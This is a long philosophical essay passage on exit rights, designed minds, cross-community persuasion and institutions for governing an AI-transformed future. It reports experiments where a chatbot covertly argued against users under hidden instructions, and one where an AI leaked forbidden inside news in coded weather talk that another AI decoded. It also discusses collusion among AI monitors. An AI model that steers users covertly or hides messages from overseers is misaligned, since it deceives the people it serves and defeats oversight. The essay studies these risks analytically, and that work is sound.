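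A society can have every other component of the right to leave and still have designed its members never to wish to go. Ramsahoye warns of a state that manufactures contented citizens. Such a state could open its borders, advertise its neighbours and pay for travel, and nobody would leave. Kukathas would have to call these citizens free, because he holds that the origin of people's preferences has no bearing on their freedom. Baccarini and Perhat offer a reason to disagree. They imagine a judge, Meghan, who convicts a defendant in good faith after an intelligence agency has hidden evidence from her. She follows her best judgment, but the result reflects the agency's conscience and not hers. This argument applies to designers who deceive the minds they make, but not to those who design a mind that has all the facts, reasons well and still wants to stay.

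Every culture constrains its members, even when it also liberates them, as the legal scholar Janet Halley writes in *Culture Constrains*, so the objection cannot simply be that someone else shaped what the mind wants. A narrower test is whether the mind's wish to stay depends on how the community treats it. If it would want to leave once the community began to torture it, its present contentment is some evidence that its life is acceptable, and its rulers still risk losing it. A mind that would want to stay whatever happened provides no such evidence by staying, and its right to leave does not limit what the rulers can do to it.

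A mind can be happy and still lack the capacity to want to leave. It is unclear what anyone should do about such a mind. Its makers did not override any earlier wishes, because it had none, and changing it now would go against the only wishes it has. A ban on creating such minds would avoid the dilemma, but inspectors would have to examine designs before anyone ran them.

Adults might also choose to remove the wish to leave from their own minds. Kukathas illustrates acting on conscience and against autonomy with Odysseus, who had himself tied up so that he could hear the sirens and still sail home. Baccarini and Perhat point out that Odysseus also blocked the ears of his crew, some of whom might have thought the song worth dying for. Adults who edit only their own minds are doing what Odysseus did to himself, but editing the minds of children or citizens is closer to what he did to his crew.

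For people who exist as software, leaving may not end a community's hold on them. Suppose Ben leaves, but the community kept a file of him from the day before and starts running it. A copy of Ben is then still inside. The rulers could also wait until he decides to go and then replace him with a version from before he became unhappy. The right to leave would therefore have to cover every running copy and include the right to take or delete stored ones. Copying also makes it harder to gain admission elsewhere, since a community that would welcome one Ben may refuse ten thousand.

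Simulated beings whose owner controls the hardware depend on the owner for everything on the list. The owner can cut their connection to the outside, edit their memories, or stage a fake embassy to find out who wants to leave. Travel would be easy, since it only means moving a file, but the owner has to send the file. Delays are worse when the simulation runs fast. If it runs a thousand times faster than the world outside, a month's wait for an inspector lasts about 82 years for those inside. The right to leave means little here unless an outside body can reach the machine without the owner's help, which is much more intrusive than an embassy in a city.

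Distance alone can keep people from leaving an interstellar settlement. If the nearest neighbour is ten light-years away and ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light, a dissident who asks for admission waits 20 years for a reply and then travels for 100, by which time the hosts may have changed their minds. Someone who exists as software could make the journey as a signal in ten years, but would need access to the settlement's transmitter and hosts willing to run them. Ramsahoye expects distance to preserve diversity, and observes that it could also let local lock-ins persist for thousands of years.

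Ramsahoye also wants a way for groups that dislike every existing community to found a new one. In a remote settlement, this could mean leaving part of the star system empty for dissenters. Those who could not survive there would need a voice in how their own community is run. Okin thought this important even where people can leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her point with devout Catholic women who love their Church and want a part in governing it. A right to leave does not help them, because using it would mean losing the Church they value.

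### When outsiders may step in

If exit fails, somebody has to decide whether outsiders may act. The table compares four thresholds for acting. In the table, "the enforcer" is whichever common institution or group of civilisations has the power to intervene.

| Outsiders may intervene | What a community may still do | What abuse the enforcer might commit |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Anything to its own members, including holding them by force | Sell its silence, or return people who escape |
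| Only when exit is blocked | Treat harshly anyone who is able to leave | Declare a contented population brainwashed |
| Only for severe suffering | Deceive, confine or design its members, if they do not suffer severely | Search every home and computer |
| To enforce a full list of rights | Only what the list allows | Pick its targets, since almost everyone breaks some item |

A rule of never intervening goes further than Kukathas, who at least denies communities the right to hold anyone against their will. Its main attraction is peace, because no civilisation could use a rescue as a pretext for conquest. But a community could then run millions of suffering minds without anyone else intervening, and the strong defences that keep conquerors out would also protect the abuse.

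Allowing intervention only when exit is blocked suits a framework based on choice. Ramsahoye adopts a version of this rule, under which communities that deny exit and entry lose the full protection of non-interference and may face targeted, non-violent intervention. How much intervention the rule allows depends on what counts as being able to leave. Inspectors can fairly easily check whether a gate is locked and whether there is a ship, but they need access to schools to check what people know. To check whether people are capable of wanting to leave, inspectors have to judge the minds of people who say they are content, and a government can exploit such judgements. In Xinjiang, the Chinese state has barred Uighurs under 18 from mosques and stopped pupils from using their own language in classrooms, and has defended this partly as a way to keep children's futures open.

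This threshold also misses those who cannot use a right to leave. An infant, an animal or a simple simulated creature may suffer without understanding what leaving means. Others stay because they cannot take their children or an elderly parent with them. Severe suffering is a better reason to help them, and one that depends on less agreement about how to live. The political philosopher Brian Barry, whom Baccarini and Perhat follow, argues that people everywhere recognise certain things as bad, such as physical pain, hunger and mutilation. He discusses a complaint that smallpox vaccination in India had left the goddess Sittala Devi without a purpose. Her worshippers had valued her because they believed she protected them from smallpox, so they too preferred health to sickness.

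Barry's argument supports a short list of harms for humans, though an enforcer would still have to distinguish a starving prisoner from a fasting monk. The argument is much less reliable for artificial minds. A maker could train a mind to report pleasure whatever it felt, or to scream while feeling nothing. The threshold would also allow no action against a community that kept its members ignorant, obedient and comfortable.

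A full list of rights would cover such a community. Okin thinks a liberal state should make clear to groups that it will not tolerate violations of their members' rights, preferably through education but by punishment where necessary. She also argues that virtually no culture would pass a test against sex discrimination that extended to private life. She may well be right, but if failing that test were grounds for intervention, nearly every community would be permanently in breach, and the enforcer could act against whichever one it wanted to weaken. Parekh calls her demand that minorities reform before they receive group rights "impractical, dangerous, and counterproductive".

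Kymlicka (2019) argues that the case for human rights depends on whether relations between groups are just. He agrees with critics who say that talk of human rights contributed to the unjust colonisation of non-Western peoples, and he thinks it can make matters worse wherever relations are unjust. But he also argues that when relations are more or less just, refusing to enforce rights abandons the weak to the powerful in their own communities. An enforcer much stronger than the communities it supervises would have to show that its relations with them are more or less just, and it would probably be judging its own conduct.

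An order could combine two of the thresholds. It could require open gates, passage and a place of refuge everywhere, and allow inspection for severe suffering on behalf of those who cannot leave. It could also limit the response to an offer of refuge, which is harder to turn into a conquest than a landing by troops. But hidden hardware would defeat this scheme unless inspectors could search for it, and a power to search every computer would itself be a target for capture. Distance is a further obstacle, because rescuers travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would reach the settlement ten light-years away more than a century after the abuse began. The settlers would therefore need to take any protection with them when they set out.

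## Persuasion and information as interference

A rule of non-interference forbids force, which is fairly easy to recognise. Influence through words, pictures and example is harder to judge, because communities that trade or exchange visitors change each other all the time, and banning all such influence would mean banning contact. The rule therefore has to distinguish influence that a community must tolerate from influence that it may treat as an attack.

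### Six ways to change a neighbour

Suppose a farming settlement bans artificial minds, and a larger neighbour wants it to lift the ban.

| Kind of influence | What the neighbour does | Interference? |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Blocks the settlement's shipping until it gives in | Yes |
| Deception | Sends false data showing that the harvest will fail without AI | Yes |
| Covert steering | Gives the schools free teaching software, which selects true stories that make artificial minds look kind | Yes, if the settlers don't know about the selection |
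| Open argument | Broadcasts its case under its own name | Usually not |
| Attractive example | Lets visitors see that its people live for 500 years | No |
| Knowledge that others exist | Nothing, but its city lights show up in the settlers' telescopes | No |

The teaching software is a hard case because every story in it is true. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, but they disagree about what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) attributes one influential account to Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who define it as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily notice. Alan Strudler's version suggests a practical test of whether the influence works only because its target does not know how it works. By this test, if the neighbour published its rule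 for choosing stories and the pupils' parents then rejected the software, the neighbour's influence had been covert.

Some influence is unavoidable, but that does not excuse designing it to get a particular result. The neighbour might reply that every schoolbook has to leave something out. The encyclopedia answers a similar defence with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into one another but are not entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

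Defining manipulation as hidden influence is too narrow, because it excludes nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which their targets usually notice. A ban on covert influence would not stop a neighbour from openly sending a settlement the same reproach every hour for a century, so the settlement would also need the right to switch off its receiver. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, classes manipulation as a form of power, along with persuasion, coercion and physical force, which is a reason not to assume that influence without weapons is harmless.

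Accepting open argument assumes that listeners can judge it. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. But listeners may be unable to judge the reasons they are given if the speaker is far more capable than they are. Such a speaker could pick from thousands of true arguments the one that a particular listener cannot answer, and leave out everything that counts against it.

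A neighbour can influence a settlement by its example, or just by being known to exist, without doing anything to it. If being visible counted as interference, the neighbour would have to hide its cities, and the rule would restrict how it lives at home. Yet a glimpse of people who live for 500 years might persuade the settlement's members to leave faster than any broadcast would. A ban on interference therefore cannot guarantee that a culture will survive.

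### Walls between communities

Ramsahoye builds on the economist Robin Hanson, who divides the problems of any utopia into its garden (the life people lead inside), its world (the larger order it belongs to) and its wall (its arrangements for dealing with outsiders). Hanson imagines humans living in one quarter of a vast city of aliens, too few to support themselves and unable to understand or simply trust their neighbours. He thinks little can be said in general about gardens, since they depend on details of the people in them, and that a single utopia will have little say over its world. Walls are a better subject for theory, because utopias with very different gardens could use similar ones. For example, they could pay outsiders only for results, which they can do without sharing the outsiders' values or understanding their methods.

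Hanson's wall is mainly a way of doing business. Ramsahoye is more concerned with what gets through it, and describes a whole civilisation by two properties. Cultural integrity is how well its communities keep their own cultures as newcomers arrive and generations pass. Permeability is how easily people and ideas cross the borders between communities. Each can be high or low, which gives four outcomes.

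| | Borders hard to cross | Borders easy to cross |
|---|---|---|
| High cultural integrity | Meta-dystopian enclosure: every community is a closed system, and harmful ones last as long as good ones | Meta-utopian uplift: communities stay distinct while people and ideas move between them |
| Low cultural integrity | Cultural collapse: communities lose their identities, and nothing comes in from outside to revive them | Monocultural takeover: one culture spreads until it has replaced the others |

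He describes a middle case, a "clash of civilisations", in which several cultures compete for survival and supremacy and the result is still open. The present world is roughly in this state, though he thinks immigration controls and the lack of free land bring it closer to enclosure.

Monocultural takeover can happen in three ways. A set of ideas may spread because it is good at spreading, without anybody intending it to replace the rest. A state with a decisive lead in AI may impose its culture by force, and later generations then absorb it as their own. Or everyone may willingly adopt one vision of the good society. Non-interference clearly forbids only the use of force. Ramsahoye still counts willing adoption as a loss, because a single culture would miss values that other cultures might have discovered. Nozick's framework does not value variety for its own sake, so it would give nobody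 grounds to object to willing adoption.

Ramsahoye would call the enclosure of communities a lesser catastrophe even if every community were good and everyone already lived in the one they preferred, because nothing would select the morally more advanced communities over the others. He assumes that some communities are more advanced and that contact would help people find out which, and many of the communities would deny both. He illustrates cultural collapse with medieval Europe, which he describes as stagnant until renewed contact with the Islamic and Byzantine worlds helped revive it. Historians dispute how stagnant it was, so the example is more useful for explaining what he means than for judging how likely such a collapse is.

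The matrix treats integrity and permeability as separate, but Ramsahoye defines integrity partly as resistance to outside influence, and the simplest way to resist outside influence is to close the border. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one part of Ramsahoye's article, calls this the symmetry problem. A community afraid of takeover can close its borders, filter incoming information and control what members come across, but the same measures trap members, silence dissent and block the moral learning that comes from seeing how others live. For example, a filter that stops a hostile campaign may also stop letters from relatives who left and are happier.

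A central authority could impose such controls, but they could also spread without one. If open communities lose members to neighbours that recruit aggressively, each has a reason to close, even if all of them would rather stay open. Aggarwal concludes that communities can avoid both takeover and enclosure only if their defences can keep out attacks while letting everything else in, and nobody yet knows whether this is possible.

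Ramsahoye would like technology to make defence against hostile ideas reliably stronger than attack, so that borders could stay open. If attack turns out to be stronger, he argues, the order would have to exclude expansionist cultures or even eliminate them. An order founded on non-interference would then be destroying communities because their ideas spread too easily. His main example of what contact can achieve is the British East India Company's ban on the burning of widows in India. Outside influence did end a local practice, but the company was a ruling power enforcing a law, so the example gives him little evidence that argument alone would have been enough.

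### What experiments have found about AI persuasion

Recent experiments give some idea of how strong the attack might be. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, in which they tried to persuade 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours.

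The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved it another 4.6 points. Professional canvassers moved it 6.9 points, and AI moved it 5.9 points more than they did. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years added about 7 pence to the average gift, and AI added about 21 pence.

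The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation very closely predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Whether people felt their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. Even open argument between strangers therefore only partly met Simon's standard of reasons that people can inspect.

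These results suggest that a community could defend itself selectively by limiting how fast outside speakers may talk to its members, without restricting what they say. But the slowed AI was still as persuasive as the best-trained humans in the study, and a neighbour could run one for each member of the community.

A covert campaign had much less effect. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that argued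 openly against their view.

Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point shift could easily be due to chance. One reason for the small effect is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's chatbot, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. More exposure did not clearly help. Users whose earlier chats offered the most openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions changed no more. On average, users in the covert group found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using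 it.

In this experiment, the covert influence that non-interference forbids had much less effect than the open influence it permits. A community that guarded only against covert influence would therefore miss the larger threat, though covert steering is still unacceptable because even a failed attempt to deceive people wrongs them. Requiring speakers to identify themselves may not help much. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI wrote every reply, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and were persuaded more.

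Outside experiments, people can ignore an AI that tries to persuade them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found little sign that AI had swayed voters in that year's American midterm elections. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from only 1.7% of them. The election results make a large effect unlikely, though they have too many causes to rule out a small one. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out the case of an AI that controls a platform. That case is closer to what a settlement would face if a neighbour's software ran its schools and news.

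Some evidence also supports a defence that filters content. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could move belief substantially in either direction. Instructing it to use only accurate information greatly reduced its power to promote the theories, and later corrections reversed the damage. A border that blocked falsehoods and let true foreign messages through would be selective in Aggarwal's sense. However, the researchers controlled the AI, and a hostile neighbour would not accept such an instruction. The community would have to check claims at its own border, which would not help in a dispute about values, where both sides may have their facts right.

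None of these experiments measures a lasting takeover. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, and the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was the effect on donations after about four and a half months. The effect of repeated conversations depends on whether the last 1.9 points also fade. Suppose somebody has one such conversation every ten months, always pushing the same way. If each interval removes the same share of the accumulated shift, the shift left before the next conversation levels off at about 2.2 points. If the 1.9 points are permanent and add up, ten conversations leave a shift of 19 points in a little over eight years. Both are toy models, and the experiments cannot distinguish between them.

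The participants were also adults with settled lives, friends who disagreed with the AI, and other sources of news. One culture usually replaces another over generations, through children, schools, language and careers, and experiments lasting a few months don't include these processes. Future systems will also be more capable than the ones in these studies. The results count against the fear that a few clever messages could convert a civilisation, but they are much less informative about a powerful neighbour that raises that civilisation's next generation.

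### Firewalls and the people behind them

A firewall is a barrier that stops information in one layer or community from reaching another. Cleo Nardo's essay *Stratified Utopia* proposes keeping familiar human life near Earth, putting stranger uses of resources further out, and stopping information from flowing inwards. By this standard, even knowing that others exist counts as interference.

Nardo gives three reasons. The inhabitants of an inner layer want recognisable human lives, and news from outside would make their world feel like science fiction. They might also find it hard to care about ordinary concerns if they knew about galaxy-scale projects. Finally, outer powers might change the inhabitants' values, intentionally or not, by offering trades, presenting arguments or merely broadcasting that they exist.

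The persuasion experiments bear only on the last of these, and they support a barrier against arguments better than a barrier against all knowledge. People have already learned from astronomy that they are tiny, and they still care about weddings and exams. Learning of minds that do everything better might be much more discouraging, but the essay gives no evidence on this. Total ignorance would also be hard to maintain. Large-scale building around nearby stars would change the stars' light, so the keepers of the firewall would have to ban astronomy or fake the sky, which would mean deceiving people to protect them from influence.

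The essay recognises that the arrangement seems unjust. By most measures of welfare, people in the inner layers have worse lives than people further out, and they do not know it. Someone there might die of a disease that outsiders could easily cure. Nardo describes this as sacrificing people's welfare for other values, such as tradition and freedom.

The proposed remedy is uplift at death. When inhabitants of any layer except the outermost ones die, they get a new life further out, in a physical body or as software, if they would endorse this on reflection. Those who believe death should be final stay dead. Alternatively, someone could copy a person at several points in life, so that one copy carries on as before and another moves outwards.

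Uplift helps only if the person who wakes up is the one who died. If that person is a copy, the inhabitant has had the worse life and gained nothing from uplift. Copying people while they are alive has the same problem more obviously, because the one who stays behind gains nothing. Even if uplift preserves the person, it cannot undo decades of pain, and the family left behind grieves for someone who is still alive. It is also a poor substitute for a right to leave, because it comes too late to help the inhabitant bargain for better treatment from the community.

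Uplift also depends on whether an inhabitant would want it, but nobody can ask openly, because understanding the question would require knowledge that the firewall is meant to keep out. Someone outside therefore has to predict the answer. The prediction could be wrong in either direction, and a person who wanted death to be final could object only after being revived.

People can consent to some kinds of ignorance. A patient can refuse to hear the result of a genetic test, because she knows what sort of fact she is giving up and can change her mind. An adult who moved to a sealed settlement after a fair look at the alternatives would be in a similar position, as long as the settlement kept a way to ask about the outside. If she also had her memory of the outside erased, her earlier self would have consented, but her later self could not withdraw, because she would not know there was anything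 to withdraw from. Her children would never have consented. The encyclopedia reports a widespread view among medical ethicists that manipulation makes consent invalid, so if the children's upbringing were designed to make them content with ignorance, their contentment would not count as consent either.

A more defensible firewall would hide the details of other ways of life but let everyone learn that they exist, that some offer longer and easier lives, and that any adult may ask to hear more, much as in UniGov's compulsory class. This would give up the purely familiar world that Nardo's first reason is meant to protect, but keep most of the protection against arguments and offers. Somebody would still have to write the description, decide which messages to let through, and answer the people who asked. Whoever did this would know what the inhabitants did not, and could steer them with much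 less risk of discovery than any neighbour would face.

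## Institutions between a single world authority and none

Maintaining a firewall, inspecting a community for people trapped in it and judging an alleged covert campaign all require power over communities that may not trust whoever holds it. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, an early sketch of a route through the AI transition, warns of both unilateral domination, in which one actor or tight coalition takes control, and competitive erosion, in which rivalry wears away what people value. An intermediate institution has to prevent both, but it could itself become the actor that takes control.

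### Tasks and limits

Such an institution has four tasks:

1. Settle disputes. If two civilisations claim the same asteroid belt, somebody has to give a ruling that each expects the other to obey.
2. Police borders. This means stopping armed entry, and also keeping a way out open for people who want to leave.
3. Handle harms that spread. Self-copying mining machines that drift out of their home system endanger everyone, even if their makers meant no harm.
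4. Admit new members. A breakaway group needs recognition before the other rules protect it, and somebody has to decide whether ten thousand copies of one person count as one community or many.

The institution must be unable to dictate members' internal affairs, stop them from leaving, or increase its own budget and powers without their consent. It must also be unable to defeat all of them together, because otherwise nobody could enforce the other limits.

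A common force is safe only within a narrow range of strength, as a toy example shows. Suppose ten civilisations each have 10 units of military strength, which add up when they fight together. A common force of 15 units can beat any single violator, but two members acting together can beat it. A force of 120 units could beat all ten at once, which would make it a singleton. The force therefore has to be stronger than the strongest member and weaker than the coalition that would actually form against it. That coalition may be much smaller than ten, since some members will be far away, frightened or bribed.

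Uneven growth can leave no workable size for the force. If one of ten civilisations grows to 100 units while the rest stay at 10, a force that can stop it needs more than 100. The other nine have only 90 between them, so they would need the largest civilisation's help to stop the force that protects them from it.

In the first three of the table's six designs, the members hold the means of enforcement. In the last three, the centre has its own means of enforcement, and fewer actors control them in each successive design.

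| Design | Powers of the centre | Who staffs it | If too weak | If too strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign states under a non-intervention norm | Condemns aggression; authorises force if the leading powers agree | Diplomats chosen by governments | Great powers exempt themselves | Leading powers rule the rest jointly |
| Kant's league of free states | Holds members to a promise of peace; takes in new ones | Delegates of the members | Members leave or ignore it in a crisis | The league coerces outsiders |
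| Mutual monitoring | None of its own; members' machines watch one another and combine against an attacker | Machines that many powers own | Attackers hide, or the others fail to act together | The machines collude, or one power captures them |
| Interplanetary federation | Makes and enforces law on matters that cross worlds; guarantees basic rights | Elected representatives | Distant worlds secede | The centre absorbs its members' powers |
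| Hosts and tenants | Watches all computing hardware; vetoes disruptive acts | A few very capable AIs | Hosts fight one another | Tenants have no remedy against a host |
| AI guardian | Prevents conquest, runaway copying and rival superintelligences | One AI | A hidden rival escapes | Mistaken values become permanent |

### States and leagues

Under a non-intervention norm, each state has supreme authority within its own territory and the others do not interfere. People usually trace the idea to the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, though many historians doubt that its treaties established such a norm. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a book chapter on weapons that small groups could make, praises the settlement because dozens of armed parties kept a balance that lasted centuries before collapsing. The balance kept several powers in existence but did not protect every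 one. Between 1772 and 1795 Prussia, Austria and Russia divided up Poland, partly so that none of them would gain on the others. A small civilisation among much larger ones could be divided up in the same way.

The United Nations Charter forbids states to attack one another and lets the Security Council authorise force against an aggressor. On paper, this gives the UN more power than Kant's league would have. But each of the Council's five permanent members has a veto, and in February 2022 Russia used its veto to block a resolution against its own invasion of Ukraine. In *Brightening the Skies*, the planetary scientist Ian Crawford (2022) argues that the UN is weak because its founders based it on state sovereignty, and that in practice it is one more forum where states pursue their own interests.

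In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that independent neighbouring states are essentially in a state of war unless a union prevents hostilities. He wrote that the rational course would be for them to accept coercive laws and form one international state. Crawford opens his case for world government with this passage. But Kant added that states do not want such a state, and that the available substitute is a league that prevents war and gradually expands. Scholars still dispute how strong a union he had in mind.

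The league has no army, so it depends on its members' own reasons to keep the peace. Kant expected republics to be cautious about war, because citizens who must fight and pay for a war will hesitate to approve one. If machines did the fighting and earned the revenue, citizens would risk and pay much less, and this reason for caution would weaken.

A strong league can be hard to tell from a government. Max Weber defined a state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate force within a territory. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper on whether competition or deliberate choice will shape the long run, Assadi is unsure whether the United States was one state or many by this definition under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789. The Americans then replaced the Articles with a stronger union, so a weak league may not stay weak.

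### Many powers watching one another

The Foresight chapter is from *Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, 2024), an updated version of a book Duettmann wrote with Mark Miller and Christine Peterson. The chapter starts from the fear that cheap biotechnology or nanotechnology will let a few people kill nearly everyone. A world government could watch for this, but its power would attract people who want to abuse it, others could blackmail its honest leaders, and if it destroyed itself, it might destroy civilisation too.

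The alternative is an "active shield", an automated network of sensors and machines that detects and stops attacks. Many powers would each own a part of it, and the parts would monitor both one another and the public. If one part attacked, the others would together shut it down. Everyone could inspect the rules and designs. To limit spying, the sensors would encrypt their recordings and reveal only those that matched triggers the parties had agreed on in advance. This is modelled on bomb-sniffing dogs, which detect explosives in a suitcase without revealing what else is inside.

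Mutual monitoring works on a small scale. Assadi cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's study of fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who were at risk of overfishing their waters in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences, divided the area into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved along one spot each day. No outside authority enforced the scheme. Anyone who fished in the wrong spot took another fisher's turn, and that fisher, who had the most reason to complain, was there to see it. Violations are harder to see in a hidden laboratory, and civilisations, unlike the fishers, would not be neighbours who meet every day.

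Foresight Institute acknowledges other difficulties. The sensors would have to detect dangerous activity at the scale of molecules, in small buildings and perhaps in homes. The other parts of the shield could detect a machine that attacked someone, but not one that secretly passed private data to its owner. The precedent of ThinThread, a US National Security Agency prototype, is also discouraging. It would decrypt data about a person only if a judge found probable cause, but the agency cancelled it, and its eventual replacement lacked these protections.

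The monitors might also collude. The Foresight Institute's chapter *Welcome New Players* describes an experiment in which researchers gave an AI bad inside news about Microsoft and told it not to disclose the news, but allowed it to discuss the weather. When asked about the shares, the AI wrote about clouds on the horizon, and another AI decoded the remark correctly. One experiment cannot establish how often this would happen, but mutual monitoring fails if the monitors can communicate secretly. Using the same supplier would make the problem worse, because if ten powers all used copies of one AI as monitors, a flaw or hidden loyalty in it would affect all ten.

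The later chapter also says that voluntary cooperation can break down once one member is nearly as large as all the others combined. Mutual monitoring has the same difficulty with a member that large as a common force does, and it has no central reserve to draw on.

The parties affected can settle some spreading harms by bargaining, instead of leaving them to the shield or a judge. Economists influenced by Ronald Coase argue that rational parties would always find an efficient bargain if bargaining cost nothing. Suppose a shipyard's debris costs each of a thousand neighbours 1 credit, and a debris shield costs 400. The neighbours would gain 600 credits in total by buying the shield, but if negotiating costs each of them 2 credits, they will not bother, because that is more than the debris costs them. If AI agents cut the cost of negotiating to 0.01 credits each, the neighbours would still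 gain 590. Obadia (2026), a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, argues that AI is already lowering these costs by finding partners, negotiating and checking that people keep their agreements.

Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* builds a positive vision of life with AGI around this kind of decentralised coordination. The Justified Posteriors interview *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM* discusses the potential and limits of a world in which agents constantly barter for people. One limit is that bargaining has to start from rights somebody else has settled. Those rights determine whether the neighbours pay the shipyard for a clear sky or the shipyard pays them for permission to scatter debris. Easy negotiation also doesn't stop a strong party from taking what it could have bought, so it would reduce the work of an intermediate institution without replacing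 it.

### A federation of worlds

A federation has a central government that makes its own laws and can enforce them, but it leaves to its members whatever they can handle separately. The international relations scholar Daniel Deudney makes the main case against building one in space. His *Dark Skies* (2020) argues that settling space would lead to war or tyranny. He supports defending Earth against asteroids and using satellites to check that states keep treaties, but opposes colonies, mining and large construction in space.

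He argues that war would come from powers competing for resources, and from colonies' conflicts with one another and with Earth. Anyone who can push an asteroid away from a planet can also push one towards it. Over a long time, settlers might evolve into beings with little in common with humans.

Deudney argues that space colonies would make tyranny more likely both on Earth and in the colonies. If nobody lived beyond Earth, a government of the whole planet would have no outside enemies, so it could do without a large army and keep its power divided. Once there were independent colonies, it would be one government among several and would have to arm, and frightened citizens would accept less freedom in return for safety. Deudney also follows the astrobiologist Charles Cockell in expecting the colonies' harsh environment to favour total control, because whoever runs the machines that people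 need to breathe can easily rule them.

Deudney would therefore postpone settlement for at least several centuries. A delay that long would need an authority able to stop every launch, so it doesn't avoid the problem of a strong centre.

Crawford accepts most of the dangers but attributes them to the absence of common government, which is already a danger on Earth. He thinks humanity must solve that problem at home to survive, and that it could then extend the solution to its colonies. Each new colony would join a federation when it was founded, so it would never become a foreign threat, and the federal constitution would guarantee its inhabitants' rights against local rulers. Federations are well suited to this because they can add members without changing their basic structure. The United States grew from 13 states to 50 in this way, and Crawford says its federal institutions could deal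 with a Martian colony much as they deal with Hawaii.

The American case supports Crawford less than he suggests. He acknowledges the Civil War but argues that the states would have fought more wars without a union, and he points to the larger number of wars among the new countries of South America. But this comparison counts only wars between members, and the United States often expanded by conquering peoples outside the union. Crawford also writes that no state has lapsed into totalitarianism. Yet several states kept millions of people in slavery until the 1860s, and for most of the following century their governments prevented most Black citizens from voting. The Constitution guaranteed every state a republican government throughout this period, which shows that a guarantee of rights in a federal constitution can go unenforced for generations.

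Deudney and Crawford each rely heavily on a single precedent. Deudney thinks interplanetary government is impractical partly because attempts to federate the British Empire failed, a comparison Crawford finds forced. The empire's scattered colonies look at least as much like settled planets as do the American states, Crawford's precedent. But neither case involved AI, and two cases are a small sample.

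Crawford's argument is strongest on distance within the solar system. In 1787 a message from New Hampshire to Georgia might take weeks, while a radio signal reaches Mars in about 20 minutes at most and Pluto in about five hours. Messages would therefore cross the solar system faster than they crossed the original United States. This comparison assumes that citizens think at human speed. For minds that run a thousand times faster, the 20 minutes to Mars would seem like two weeks, and the five hours to Pluto like nearly seven months. A federal parliament might then be far too slow for its fastest citizens.

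The argument no longer works between stars. Crawford (2014), in *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation*, expects political union across such distances to look hopeless without faster-than-light communication, but leaves open whether anarchy between stars is inevitable. Answers from the capital could take decades, so a federation could plausibly cover at most one star system, and relations between systems would have to rest on something more like Kant's league.

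### Hosts and guardians

The two designs with the strongest central authority come from informal online discussions, and nobody has worked them out in detail. In the host-and-tenant arrangement, every mind that originates from Earth is either a governing AI, called a host, or a tenant of one. The hosts monitor all computing hardware so that no tenant can secretly build a stronger AI. Tenants need permission for anything that might seriously disrupt others, but otherwise live as they like. The hosts might not need to be vastly superhuman, since they could also prevent anything else from becoming vastly superhuman.

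One argument for expecting decent treatment is that hosts would have no use for their tenants. Farmers keep animals in bad conditions because it is profitable, whereas a host would gain nothing by exploiting its tenants. This removes one motive for cruelty, but governments now have to treat people well mainly because they need them, and that reason would disappear too. A host would lose nothing if its tenants left, so the right to move to another host would give them no bargaining power. The host might also find a better use for the space and energy they take up.

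The hosts must also keep the peace among themselves. Humans cooperate partly because nobody can do everything alone and partly because they like company. An AI that can run more copies of itself needs partners less and may not care for company. If an AI is a huge trained network that nobody can interpret, other AIs could not determine whether to trust it by reading its code. Hosts could still cooperate as nations do, by learning to predict one another from experience, negotiating, and rewarding good conduct, though these methods do not always prevent war between nations.

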